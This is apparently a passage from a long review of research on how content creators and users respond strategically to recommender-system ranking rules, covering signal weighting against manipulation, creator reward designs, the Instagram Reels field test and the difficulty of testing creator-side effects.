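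In simulations, publishers rarely stopped changing their pages when the whole reward went to the closest page. Dekel and colleagues prove that publishers always settle if citations fall linearly with distance and the answer uses every publisher's page. If the system selects only some of the pages, as most AI search systems do, there is no such guarantee. Softmax, a smoother rule, usually led to a stable result in the simulations, but it can fail to do so when it strongly favors the closest pages.

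Giving everything to the closest page produced the most relevant citations and usually the most relevant answers, even though publishers kept changing their pages. It was also the worst rule for publishers, who had to depart furthest from what they wanted to write. Using more pages generally made publishers better off but the answers less relevant. The simulations had five publishers, who could move anywhere in a square. The model gives each page a position but no measure of accuracy, so the analysis can't show whether competing for citations would lead publishers to invent facts.

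## How should a platform weight signals that creators can manipulate?

Platforms can't stop creators from adapting, but they decide how much weight each signal gets. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli et al.) compares signals by three properties. Value-faithfulness is how much more often users perform a behavior on a better item than on a worse one. Likes are more value-faithful than clicks, because people click on many things they turn out not to value. Noise is the error in the platform's predictions, which tends to be larger for rare behaviors. Netflix, for example, came to rely more on what people watched than on how they rated it, because it had far more viewing data. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for creators to manipulate the behavior.

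### Clicks against likes

In the model, two creators each offer one item, and the user values one item more than the other. The platform ranks the items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviors. If nobody games the ranking, the better item comes first with probability

Φ( Σ *w*ⱼ*F*ⱼ / √(2 Σ *w*ⱼ²*s*ⱼ) )

where *w*ⱼ is the weight on behavior *j*, *F*ⱼ is its value-faithfulness, *s*ⱼ is the variance of its noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best weights for users are proportional to *F*ⱼ / *s*ⱼ.

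Creators can raise the prediction for a behavior by *e*ⱼ at a cost of *a*ⱼ*e*ⱼ²/2, and coming first is worth 1 to them. In equilibrium, both choose

*e*ⱼ = *f* × *w*ⱼ / *a*ⱼ

where *f* is how much one more point of score would raise the chance of coming first.

Suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 1, a variance of 1 and a manipulation cost of 1, while likes have 2, 4 and 4.

| Weight on clicks | Weight on likes | Better item comes first | Manipulation cost to each creator |
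|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 76% | 0.0241 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 84% | 0.0078 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 80% | 0.0022 |
| 0 | 1 | 76% | 0.0015 |

The best weights for users differ from the best weights for creators. Users do best when clicks get two thirds of the weight. Likes are twice as value-faithful as clicks but four times as noisy. A team that looked only at value-faithfulness would choose the third row, which is four points less accurate but cuts each creator's cost by about 70%.

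Creators are better off when signals are more value-faithful or more strategy-robust, provided the platform picks the best weights for creators. More noise can make creators better or worse off. Gaming helps little when predictions are very noisy, because the ranking is mostly luck, or when they are very precise, because a little gaming can't close the gap between items.

### When rivals' efforts cancel

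The formula for users doesn't include strategy-robustness. In the example, the better item would still come first 84% of the time if manipulating clicks took half as much effort. Both creators gain the same from an extra point of score and need the same effort to get it, so they raise their scores by the same amount and the increases cancel, as they did with Ana's and Tom's bait titles.

The result depends on creators being equally good at gaming the signal. The next table, calculated from the same equations, shows how often the better item ranks first when gaming is easier for the creator of the worse item.

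| Gaming cost for the creator of the worse item | Two thirds of the weight on clicks | Two thirds of the weight on likes |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the rival's | 84% | 80% |
| A quarter of the rival's | 78% | 79% |
| A tenth of the rival's | 52% | 76% |

In the last row, the weights that were best for users do hardly better than chance. Creators on real platforms seem likely to differ in their skill at manipulating signals, because an account that reposts bait in bulk has had far more practice than someone who posts about their garden.

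The result also depends on gaming being harmless to users. The model measures users' welfare only by which item comes first, but in the clickbait game of Immorlica and colleagues, tricks make an item worse. If the better item is worth 1 more than the other, and each unit of gaming lowers an item's value by more than about 0.57, users in the first example are better off with most of the weight on likes, because creators game less. Milli and colleagues note that the result also fails if creators' effort improves their items.

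### Seventy million links on Facebook

Milli and colleagues tested their formula for users on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. For each link, the dataset includes the number of likes and of each of the five emoji reactions. They counted a "love" as one unit of value and valued the other reactions by how closely each correlated with "love". They estimated weights from one month of data in 2017 and used them to rank the next month's most-viewed links.

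The formula put most of the weight on "love" and "wow". Its top links had more total value than those chosen by value-faithfulness alone or by Facebook's weights at the time. They also contained less misinformation and came from higher-quality websites. The results on misinformation and website quality are more convincing because the ratings came from fact-checkers and other experts, whereas the measure of value is built from the same reactions as the ranking.

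The test was easier than real ranking in that it used reaction rates from the month it was ranking, which a platform would have to predict. It also did not personalize the ranking or show it to anyone.

More importantly, it didn't test how creators would respond to new weights. Publishers made these links while Facebook was using its old weights. If "love" had become the most valuable reaction, they would have had a reason to pursue it, much as they pursued comments after Facebook's 2018 change. The researchers didn't estimate how hard any reaction is to manipulate, so the test supports allowing for noise but provides no evidence about how well the weights would work once creators adapted to them.

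### Using a signal less than the data suggest

Economists have studied what to do when people differ in how well they game. In the model of Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a platform would estimate each item's quality from a single signal:

signal = quality + weight × gaming ability

estimate = weight × signal + a constant

The weight appears in the first line because creators game a signal more when it has more weight. In the paper's main numerical example, quality and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally, so the average squared error is (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴, where *w* is the weight. The first term is the error from understating real differences in quality, and the second is the error from gaming.

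| Weight | Error | How a platform might arrive at it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Ignoring the signal |
| 1 | 1.00 | Fitting data from before anyone gamed |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | Retraining until the weight settles |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | Minimizing the error after creators respond |

A platform that relied on its old data would do no better than one that ignored the signal. If it kept retraining, the weight would go through 1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61 before settling at 0.68. In the terms of performative prediction, 0.68 is the stable weight and 0.59 is the optimal one. In the earlier example about promoting repair videos, the optimal weight was higher than the stable one because the platform profited from extra engagement, whereas this platform aims only for accuracy.

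At a weight of 0.68, the platform is already making the best use of the signal it receives, so lowering the weight slightly loses almost no accuracy. It also reduces gaming, which makes the signal more informative. For a small reduction, this gain is larger than the loss, so Frankel and Kartik conclude that a designer should give manipulable data less weight than the best fit to those data would.

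Keeping to that policy is difficult. Once the weight is 0.59 and creators game less, a new analysis of the data would put the best weight at 0.74. Gaming would return if an engineer or an automatic retraining system adopted that weight. Competition makes restraint harder too. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underuses credit data loses out to other banks, while borrowers keep gaming their scores for those banks. A small video platform might have the same problem if creators make their videos mainly for a bigger one.

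The improvement over retraining is only about 9% here, but it can be much larger when the creators with the worst content are the best at gaming. A weight above the stable one may instead be best if gaming ability is part of what the designer wants to find, as when skill at writing titles helps people discover good videos. In the example, this happens once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of the target.

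*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to several signals. Suppose two signals are equally informative about quality and would each get a weight of 0.33 if nobody gamed them, but creators' ability to game the second varies twice as much. By Ball's equations, the stable weights are 0.34 and 0.28, while the most accurate ones are 0.33 and 0.26. Most of the reduction is in the second signal's weight because that signal becomes less informative about quality when some creators inflate it more than others. If everyone could inflate it equally, no information would be lost, as in the model of Milli and colleagues.

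Ball's main result concerns scores that someone else uses, such as a credit score that a lender sees without the data behind it. The best such score gives some signals too little weight and others too much, so that it remains correct on average. A platform that does its own ranking doesn't need to compensate in this way.

### Paying people to fake their phone habits

To apply this advice, a platform has to know how easily people can manipulate each signal. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their app recorded how people used their phones, as some digital lenders do to decide who gets a loan. In some weeks it paid participants to change a single behavior, such as making more calls. The size of the response showed how hard that behavior was to manipulate. Outgoing calls and texts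 were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Participants also found it easier to change the average length of their calls than to change how much the length varied.

The researchers then built a scoring rule that minimizes the error expected after people respond to it. To compare it with standard methods, they offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When participants learned how the scoring worked, standard methods lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while the new rule lost about 8%.

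A simulation in the same paper suggests that even rough estimates of these costs are useful. Once people adapted their behavior, an ordinary regression had an average squared error of 3,961. The new rule had an error of 1.9 with the true costs and 10.8 with estimates that doubled the costs and ignored links between behaviors. Björkegren and colleagues chose the simulation to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the gap would usually be smaller.

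This is the best evidence that designers can measure strategy-robustness and benefit from it. But the participants weren't competing with each other and had little time to discover new tricks. Creators on a large platform compete and have years to experiment, so a single measurement of how hard a signal is to manipulate may soon be out of date.

### Weights that make better work pay

Besides discouraging gaming, a platform might use its weights to encourage creators to improve their work. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when this is possible.

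Their main example is a student with limited hours. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, an hour spent preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test only, and an hour spent copying adds 3 points to the homework only. Cheating and copying each raise one mark faster than studying does, but the teacher can still make studying the best choice because matching one hour of it takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating plus 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in total. If points add up, studying is best as long as neither mark counts for more than two thirds of the grade.

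If each shortcut added 5 points an hour instead, spending 2/5 of an hour on each would add as many points as an hour of studying, in less time. No weights could then make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that more complicated formulas wouldn't help, because if any rule that rewards higher marks can induce a given mix of effort, a weighted sum can too. A platform whose weights can't make better work worthwhile therefore needs different signals.

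Giving likes more weight could reward Tom for filming the missing step, but only until he found a quick way to get them, such as begging. A set of signals is more useful if only good work raises them all together. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a restaurant on a review site could pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but serving better food would raise both real reviews and real visits.

The method requires the platform to know how much each kind of effort raises each signal. These rates differ between creators, so weights that lead one creator to film more carefully may lead another to write bait. Creators must also know enough about the weights to respond as intended. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who have incomplete information about the rule, and finds that computing a suitable rule can be hard even when people know the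 rule fully.

### Listeners who train the algorithm

These models treat users' behavior as a fixed response to content, but users also know that an algorithm tracks their behavior. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and analyzed data from 657 of them. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest got no such information.

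Participants in the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the second, although songs were chosen the same way for both groups. Participants without the information fell in between, which suggests that people already assume music apps track likes.

The researchers also told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These participants gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have been trying to teach the algorithm their taste quickly rather than enjoy the songs.

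Participants may have just been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the promise of recommendations also increased other clicks on the player, such as pausing, which the instructions never mentioned. This answers the objection well for the effect of the promise, but less well for the effect of the information. If people used likes to send messages to the algorithm, the information should have had a larger effect on those expecting recommendations, and the researchers found no clear sign of that.

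Nearly half of the participants said they try to influence algorithms in everyday life too. Some keep separate accounts for different moods. Others ignore things they like to avoid seeing too many similar ones, so a platform would be wrong to treat every missing like as indifference.

Users can also make a signal better by adapting. Someone who listens to a guilty pleasure but doesn't press like may be telling the platform what they would want on reflection. More frequent likes also reduce noise by giving the platform more data. In the example with clicks and likes, suppose users press like more often once they learn that it counts, and the variance of likes falls from 4 to 2. The best weights for users then change from 2/3 on clicks and 1/3 on likes to 1/2 each. If instead weaker creators beg for likes and this halves the value-faithfulness of a like, the best weights become 0.8 on clicks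 and 0.2 on likes. A platform can't tell which of these will happen from logs collected before the change, because they record what a like meant under the old weights.

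## Can reward rules turn competition toward better content?

Besides adjusting its weights, a platform can change how much money or attention creators earn from a given rank or audience. Researchers have proposed several such reward rules since 2023, along with training methods that account for how creators will respond. Most have mathematical guarantees, but only one of the designs below has been tested on a real platform.

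### Paying for what a video adds

Platforms that share revenue usually pay creators in proportion to measures such as clicks or viewing time. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that such rules can crowd creators into popular topics. The proof covers every rule that rewards merit and is monotone. A rule rewards merit if a video that suits a viewer better never earns less than one that suits them worse, and if nobody's pay rises because a rival improved. It is monotone if the total paid to all creators never falls when one of them improves.

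Suppose four viewers want repair videos, one wants knitting and one wants birdwatching. Each of three creators picks one topic and makes a perfect video on it, and each viewer watches one video. A creator earns 1 for each viewer no one else serves. Under a monotone rule, the total pay for a viewer can't be lower with three perfect videos on offer than with one, so three repair creators share at least 4, or 1.33 each. A creator who switched to knitting would earn only 1, so all three stay with repair and the other two viewers get nothing they want.

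In the general version, one topic attracts just over half of the viewers, and many small topics attract one viewer each. Viewers then get about half of the value they could have had. If they pay equal attention to five recommended videos, they get about five sixths of that value.

Yao and colleagues propose giving up monotonicity. Their "backward" rule bases a creator's reward on how far the video is ahead of the ones ranked below it. The creator in position *i* earns

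*r*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₊₁) + *r*ᵢ₊₁(*s*ᵢ₊₁ − *s*ᵢ₊₂) + …

where *s*ᵢ is how well the video in position *i* suits the viewer, from 0 to 1, and *r*ᵢ is how much attention the viewer gives to that position. This sum is exactly what the viewer would lose if the video disappeared and the ones below it moved up. For someone who watches only one video, a second perfect repair video adds nothing, so two or more repair creators would all earn 0. One therefore moves to knitting and another to birdwatching, the remaining repair creator earns 4, and every viewer gets a video.

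In the next example, a viewer gives full attention to the first video, half as much to the second and none to the third.

| | Ana | Tom | Third creator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the video suits the viewer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | |
| Reward | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Reward if the third video improves to 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |

The total falls by two thirds even though the content has improved, because the viewer now has a good substitute for either of the top two videos.

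If the *r* values match viewers' real attention, a creator who changes a video gains exactly what the change adds to total welfare, which is viewers' value minus creators' costs. The arrangement with the highest welfare is therefore an equilibrium, and welfare rises whenever a creator makes a profitable change. But creators can still get stuck in a worse arrangement. If Ana is slightly better at repair and Tom at comedy, but Ana started in comedy and Tom in repair, neither gains by switching alone.

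The platform needs to know how well every video suits every viewer, and Yao and colleagues assume it knows this perfectly. It can tune the rule without knowing the attention values by adjusting the rule in small steps, simulating how creators respond, and keeping the changes that raise measured welfare. In simulations with artificial data and MovieLens ratings, the backward rules produced more welfare than monotone ones.

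Copying would be a problem in practice. If viewers watch only one video, a copy of Ana's video reduces her reward to nothing, so the platform would have to work out who made the original to reward her. The account that copied it also earns nothing, which would discourage the aggregators that X has tried to stop.

### Three weeks on Instagram Reels

Creators may also neglect some viewers because they don't know those viewers exist. In Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, creators try small changes and keep the ones that pay, so they can settle near a large audience and never find a better position further away. The platform, which knows more about viewers' tastes, gives each group of viewers a weight and keeps updating it:

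new weight = old weight × exp(−*a* × average satisfaction of the group)

It then rescales the weights so they average 1. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and two groups have satisfaction of 0.8 and 0.4. Their weights are 0.90 and 1.10 after one update and, if satisfaction doesn't change, 0.54 and 1.46 after five. The platform can multiply creators' pay by these weights or let more creators reach the groups with high weights. Yao and colleagues prove that a small update raises welfare if there are many creators and viewers' tastes don't overlap.

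Instagram tested the second option for three weeks on Reels, its short-video service. Four of the paper's ten authors worked at Meta, which owns Instagram. Reels normally shows people a new video only if it is among the 1% most relevant to them. The test relaxed this limit for groups with high weights, at most to the top 90%. It measured satisfaction by likes per showing and adjusted the weights daily according to how each group's figure compared with the previous two days. The treatment and control groups each contained 3% of creators and 3% of users, and users saw only videos by creators in their own group.

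| Outcome | Change relative to the control group |
|---|---|
| Likes per showing | +1.13% |
| Showings of new videos | +0.76% |
| Showings of videos less than two hours old | +3.7% |
| Topics watched per user | +0.71% |
| Daily active creators with more than 1,000 followers | +0.17% |
| Other daily active creators | +0.06% |

The gains were small. Likes per showing rose 0.43% among the five largest groups of viewers and 1.36% among the smallest groups, with no steady pattern among the groups in between. A video that used to get 50 likes per 1,000 showings would get between 50 and 51.

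Yao and colleagues take the gains as a sign that creators made more videos for neglected groups. The test doesn't establish this, because the new rule changed what people saw from the first day, so likes and topics could have risen even if no creator changed anything. The only results about creators are how many were active, which doesn't show what they made, and the paper doesn't report whether those increases are statistically significant. Among creators with more than 1,000 followers, activity went from 0.2% below the control group in the first week to 0.48% above it in the third. This is weak evidence that creators gradually responded to the new rule.

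### Dropping creators who cut corners

A platform often has to recommend a new video before it knows how good the video is, so it relies on the creator's record. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects creators' effort. In its model, the platform picks one creator in each round, and that creator earns 1. A video of quality *q* costs *q*^*c* to make, whether or not the platform picks its creator. Creators discount future income, valuing income in each round at *β* times as much as income in the round before.

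A standard learning algorithm picks a creator with a probability proportional to exp(*η* × total past quality), apart from some random exploration. The learning rate *η* usually falls over time as data accumulate. One more unit of quality today raises the chance of a pick in each later round by at most *η*. Adding up these future gains, a video of quality *q* brings in at most *ηqβ*/(1 − *β*), so it is worth making only if

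*q*^(*c* − 1) ≤ *ηβ* / (1 − *β*)

With *β* = 0.9, *c* = 2 and *η* = 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds, quality can't exceed about 0.9 after 100 rounds or 0.09 after 10,000. When the algorithm reacts more slowly, making a good video now helps its creator less in later rounds. Hu and colleagues prove that effort approaches zero in the long run under typical learning rates. Simply making the algorithm learn faster causes other problems, because there may then be no equilibrium in which all creators make the same fixed choices.

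Their remedy is to permanently stop recommending any creator who makes a single video below a quality threshold. The threshold has to be just under (*β*/*P*)^(1/*c*), where *P* is the number of creators. With ten creators and the numbers above, this formula gives 0.3. A video of that quality costs 0.09, and each creator wins a tenth of the rounds, so the average profit is 0.01 a round. Skipping the effort once saves 0.09 but gives up all future profit, which is worth 0.01 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 0.09. At a threshold of 0.31, the saving would be 0.096 and the future profit only 0.035, so creators would rather accept removal. With a threshold just below 0.3, they keep up their effort until the last round, when there is no future profit to lose.

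The threshold is low because ten creators share the audience. If all viewers have the same taste, the platform can reserve them for one creator and demand a quality of 0.95. When tastes vary, a more elaborate version gives each creator a separate audience and standard. Restricting competition can therefore raise quality in this model, because a creator who expects a large audience has more to lose.

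These results are proved mathematically, without experiments. The platform must see the quality of every video, including those it didn't recommend, and must know how patient creators are and how hard it is for them to make good videos. If the platform wrongly fails even 1% of good videos, a careful creator who posts once a week has a 41% chance of being removed within a year. Giving creators a second chance would reduce this risk but also weaken the threat of removal.

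### Training that anticipates creators

A platform can also influence creators through its predictions, without changing any payment. The usual way to make a feed more varied is to reorder a finished list so that similar items don't appear together, which does little to change what creators make next. Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, instead predict how creators will respond to a new model, and train the model to maximize

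accuracy on current items + *λ* × diversity of the items after creators respond

where *λ* sets how much diversity counts. In the terms of performative prediction, the first part is learning and the second is steering.

The model represents items and viewers as arrows of equal length. Each creator wants their item to point the same way as the average of the viewers who might see it, but turning the item takes effort. An item that starts 45° away from that average ends up 7° away if turning takes little effort and 36° away if it takes twenty times as much. The model can turn creators in different directions by adjusting how it represents viewers. This fails if two items have exactly the same potential viewers, because both creators then aim for the same average.

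Eilat and Rosenfeld tested the method on Yelp reviews of 1,520 restaurants by 236 users. In the simulation, restaurants could change features such as their cuisine or noise level, and the model retrained ten times. When restaurants could change easily, training for accuracy alone reduced diversity by about 40%, and reordering the lists helped little. Training that also favored diversity among current items lost about 13% of accuracy and preserved roughly 80% of the original diversity. With the same loss of accuracy, training that anticipated the restaurants' responses doubled it. But diversity dropped as soon as the researchers turned off the diversity term, so a platform would have to keep giving up some accuracy to maintain diversity.

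These results probably overstate what the method would achieve with real creators, because the simulated restaurants changed according to the same formula the model used to predict their changes. The platform would also need to know which users each item might reach and how expensive changes are.

Creators' responses matter even when a platform chooses a routine model setting. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, Wang, Xu and Li (2025) study how strongly a platform should regularize its estimates of viewers' tastes. Regularization reduces noise but biases the estimates toward zero, especially for niche interests with little data.

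In one of the paper's examples, a viewer has rated nine mainstream items and one niche item. The viewer's true taste is 0.8 for mainstream content and 0.6 for niche. Without a penalty, the estimates are correct on average, but the niche estimate is noisy because it depends on one rating. With a penalty of 1, the estimates average 0.72 for mainstream and 0.30 for niche. The table shows the average value the viewer gets from the top recommendation, calculated from the paper's equations.

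| | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Items stay the same | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Creators adapt | 0.99 | 0.96 |

If items stay the same, the platform only has to recognize that the viewer prefers mainstream content, and the penalty prevents mistakes. But creators who adapt make a blend that matches the estimated taste, so their content reflects the bias in that estimate.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for viewers who prefer mainstream content, the best penalty is smaller when creators adapt than when they don't, provided there are enough items and the ratings are noisy enough. For viewers who prefer niche content, the penalty should be fairly small whether or not creators adapt. In simulations using MovieLens and Amazon ratings, creators also served viewers better when the penalty was smaller. Hardt's earlier argument for a penalty addressed a different problem, in which predictions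 come true because the platform acts on them. A platform with both problems would have to compromise on the penalty.

The proof assumes that creators can match an estimated taste exactly, without effort or expense, but the Kenyan writers couldn't even predict how many views an article would get. If creators adapt only partly, the best penalty is presumably between the two cases.

### Contracts paid in attention

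Creators increasingly write with language models that draw on other people's work, so one creator's effort can improve a rival's content. This tempts everyone to leave the effort to others. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, show that two standard rules may then have no equilibrium. One gives all attention to the best item, and the other divides attention in proportion to quality. They propose a contract that promises each creator a maximum share:

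attention received = promised share × quality

Any attention left over goes to filler, such as AI-generated content, and not to rivals.

Suppose two creators are each entitled to half of the attention. Full effort lowers a creator's payoff by 0.3 and produces a quality of 0.4, or 0.8 if the other creator also works. Working alone earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 lost to effort, so both doing nothing is an equilibrium. If both work, each earns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so both working is also an equilibrium, with a fifth of the attention going to filler. Ohayon and colleagues prove that one equilibrium is always best for every creator and for total quality, but creators in this example who start with no effort would stay there.

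To find the best way to divide attention among creators, the platform has to know how burdensome effort is for each creator and who benefits from whose work. Even then, the problem is computationally hard in general. In large random networks, a simple method that comes close is to pick the creators who find effort least burdensome, including as many as the available attention can motivate.

A rival's improvement can only raise a creator's reward under this contract, and can only lower it under the backward rule. The two papers recommend different rules partly because they define welfare differently. Ohayon and colleagues add up the quality of all content, even if ten items cover the same subject, while the paper that proposes the backward rule counts only the content viewers have attention for.

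Chen and colleagues model an ad-funded platform that motivates creators by showing some people content they don't much want. They also work out how the platform should divide attention among creators. The platform sets a quality for each creator and gives no attention to anyone who delivers something else. The best contract has an "attention cliff", where creators below a cutoff in ability get no attention and those just above it get a substantial amount. Giving the less able creators a little attention would be wasteful, because it would motivate so little effort that their content wouldn't be worth watching.

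If the platform can also pay creators money, under a mild condition it pays only the most able ones. More exposure for these creators would have to come from people with no interest in the subject, and cash is the cheaper reward. When advertising becomes more profitable, the platform uses more cash and less of this unwanted exposure, which makes its recommendations more relevant.

Attention alone may not be enough to motivate other creators. Small creators on the Asian short-video platform responded only weakly to extra exposure, and small German YouTubers uploaded less after losing their modest payments and partner status.

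### When creators target the measure

All these designs need some measure of quality, taste or satisfaction, and creators may learn to raise the measure without improving their content. In the example with three videos, suppose Tom's new title raises the measured match of his video from 0.8 to 0.95 without changing the video. He moves above Ana, and his reward under the backward rule rises from 0.25 to 0.35. Measured welfare also rises by 0.10, as guaranteed. But the viewer now gives full attention to Tom's video, which is worth 0.8, and half as much to Ana's, which is worth 0.9, so the true value falls from 1.30 to 1.25.

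| Design | What the platform measures | A possible way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Backward rewards | How well each video suits each viewer | Use titles that attract the viewer's clicks |
| Group weights on Reels | Likes per showing | Ask for likes |
| Removal below a threshold | Quality of each video | Imitate the look of good videos |
| Training for diversity | Features of each item | Change the description but not the item |
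| Weaker regularization | Each viewer's tastes | Tailor bait to the viewer's habits |
| Attention contracts | Quality of each item | Imitate the look of good items |

This has precedents in the pressure that publishers reported under Facebook's points for meaningful interactions and in the reply bait on X. Likes, the measure in the Reels test, can also be gamed. Mosleh and colleagues found that low-quality news links had an advantage of about 7% in likes and reshares, which is about six times the gain in likes on Reels. News links aren't short videos, but the comparison suggests that a modest shift toward worse content could produce a gain as large as the one on Reels. The Reels paper includes no separate check, such as a survey of viewers, to distinguish such a shift from a real improvement. Gaming could also increase after the first three weeks, once creators have had time to find new tricks.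 A platform could reward creators by one measure and judge the result by another that doesn't affect their rewards, but the Reels test used likes for both.

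## Can a platform measure creators' response before a full launch?

Platforms usually test a new ranking by giving it to a random share of users and comparing them with everyone else. This works well for measuring how users respond, such as whether they watch for longer, but it largely misses how creators will respond.

Suppose an alarming title brings Tom 20% more views under the current ranking score but would bring him 20% fewer under a new one. The platform tests the new score on 1% of users. Tom's videos reach both groups, so the alarming title still brings him 0.99 × 20% − 0.01 × 20% = 19.6% more views. He has no reason to change it during the test, even though it would bring him 20% fewer views after a full launch.

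A bigger test changes Tom's incentive but still doesn't measure his response. If 60% of users get the new score, the title reduces his views by 4%, so he may drop it. But users in both groups would then see the plainer title, so comparing the groups wouldn't show the change the platform wanted to measure.

Creators also take time to adapt, as Hron and colleagues point out, so a test may end before they have done so. *Feedback Shaping* (2021), a paper on a LinkedIn feed designed to encourage people to post, describes ordinary randomized tests as adequate for measuring the impact on consumers but not on creators.

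### A random feed for two million people

In some studies, it helps that creators don't respond. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) studied how far users' own tastes explain the hateful posts they see and share. An Indian video platform with about 200 million users replaced the personalized feed with randomly chosen posts for 1% of them, or two million people. Another six million kept the usual feed as a control group.

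Over a month, people with the random feed viewed 27% fewer toxic posts, which here means abusive political posts aimed at India's Muslim minority. They also spent 35% less time on the platform. Users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment saw about half as many as similar users in the control group, but those who had seen the fewest saw more than similar control users, 13 compared with 10.

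Kalra notes that creators' incentives stayed the same because the change affected only 1% of users. If those users supplied 1% of all views, a creator of toxic posts lost only about 0.3% of their audience. The result is therefore cleaner evidence about users, but the experiment can't show what would happen if everyone got a random feed.

A random feed contains toxic posts in about the same proportion as the pool it draws from. After a full launch, creators of toxic posts could no longer count on reaching the people who like those posts most, so they might make fewer of them. Or they might post more of everything, since each extra post would have the same chance of being shown. The 27% could therefore grow or shrink, and the experiment doesn't show which.

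### Sleep reminders that kept people awake

User-side tests can also miss slow changes in the recommender itself. In spring 2022 a large Chinese short-video platform had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for eight days, it raised these videos' scores for a random 10% of users, stopping for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign changed at most about one in 400 recommendations, but total usage rose by 2.18% while it ran, and usage between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75%. Total usage stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for about six more weeks, and late-night usage was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

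Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. The reminders gave those users a chance to react, and the system learned from their reactions. The feeds shifted most toward subjects popular with people who watch celebrity videos, which supports this explanation. Viewing of live streams, which this recommender doesn't control, stayed the same.

The lasting effect is better established than the explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity videos in people's feeds was only 0.6% higher than in the control group, while the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher. If the explanation is right, the effect should also depend on how many celebrity videos a user was getting before the campaign, but the differences Luo and colleagues found between users who had been getting more and those who had been getting fewer are too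 small to distinguish from chance.

The same recommender trains on everyone's behavior, so data from the treated users may have changed the control group's feeds too. Luo and colleagues expect this to make their estimates too low. This interference, known as symbiosis bias, is a general problem with user-side tests.

The experiment measured how users and the recommender responded, but not how creators did. If the control group's feeds didn't change, a 3.9% gain among a tenth of users raised recommendations of gaming videos across the platform by only about 0.4%, which few creators would notice. If the platform had run the campaign for everyone, the gain would have been about ten times as large, and some creators might have made more gaming videos.

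### Testing on creators instead

A platform can also randomize creators, applying the new score to some creators' posts and the old score to the rest. But both groups' posts have to appear in the same feed, where the two rankings can conflict. The new ranking may put Ana's post first while the old one puts Tom's first, and only one post can be first.

Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace*, describe two earlier ways around this problem. One randomizes whole clusters of closely connected users and creators, but becomes less sensitive as the network gets denser. The other relies on assumptions about how effects spread through the network. Their own method, UniCoRn, combines the two rankings into one feed and lets engineers trade accuracy against computing time. But *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving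 Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that a team using this approach found that it biased creators' positions and gave results that were hard to interpret, and replaced it with a different way of merging the rankings.

The bias that comes from competition between the two groups is called interference. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, model how a platform picks one video from a set of candidates. The chance that it shows video *k* is

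exp(*s*ₖ + *W*ₖ*u*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ + *W*ⱼ*u*ⱼ)

where *s* is a video's old score, *u* is what the new algorithm adds, and *W* is 1 for treated videos and 0 for the others.

Suppose the new algorithm adds 0.24 to every score. After a full launch, this would cancel out of the formula and change nothing. But if it applies to only one of two otherwise equal videos, that video wins 56% of the time. Someone who simply compared the two videos' views would conclude that the new algorithm gives creators 27% more views (56/44 = 1.27).

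Zhan and colleagues found the same 56% share in a real test on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video service, in 2024. The test covered promoted videos, whose creators pay for exposure. Half of the creators got the new algorithm, but their videos received 56% of the showings. Comparing results per showing corrects for the unequal share of showings, but not for differences between viewers, and the new algorithm also sent videos to different people. Viewers of these creators' videos differed from viewers of the others by 7% to 9% on four characteristics that predict engagement.

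The researchers measured how much this mattered by dividing viewers and creators into three separate markets. One ran the mixed test, another used only the new algorithm, and the third used only the old one. Comparing the last two gives an estimate of the new algorithm's effect without interference.

| Measure of engagement | Separate markets | Usual estimates from the mixed test |
|---|---|---|
| First | No clear effect | Increase |
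| Second | Decrease | Increase |
| Third | Increase | Increase |

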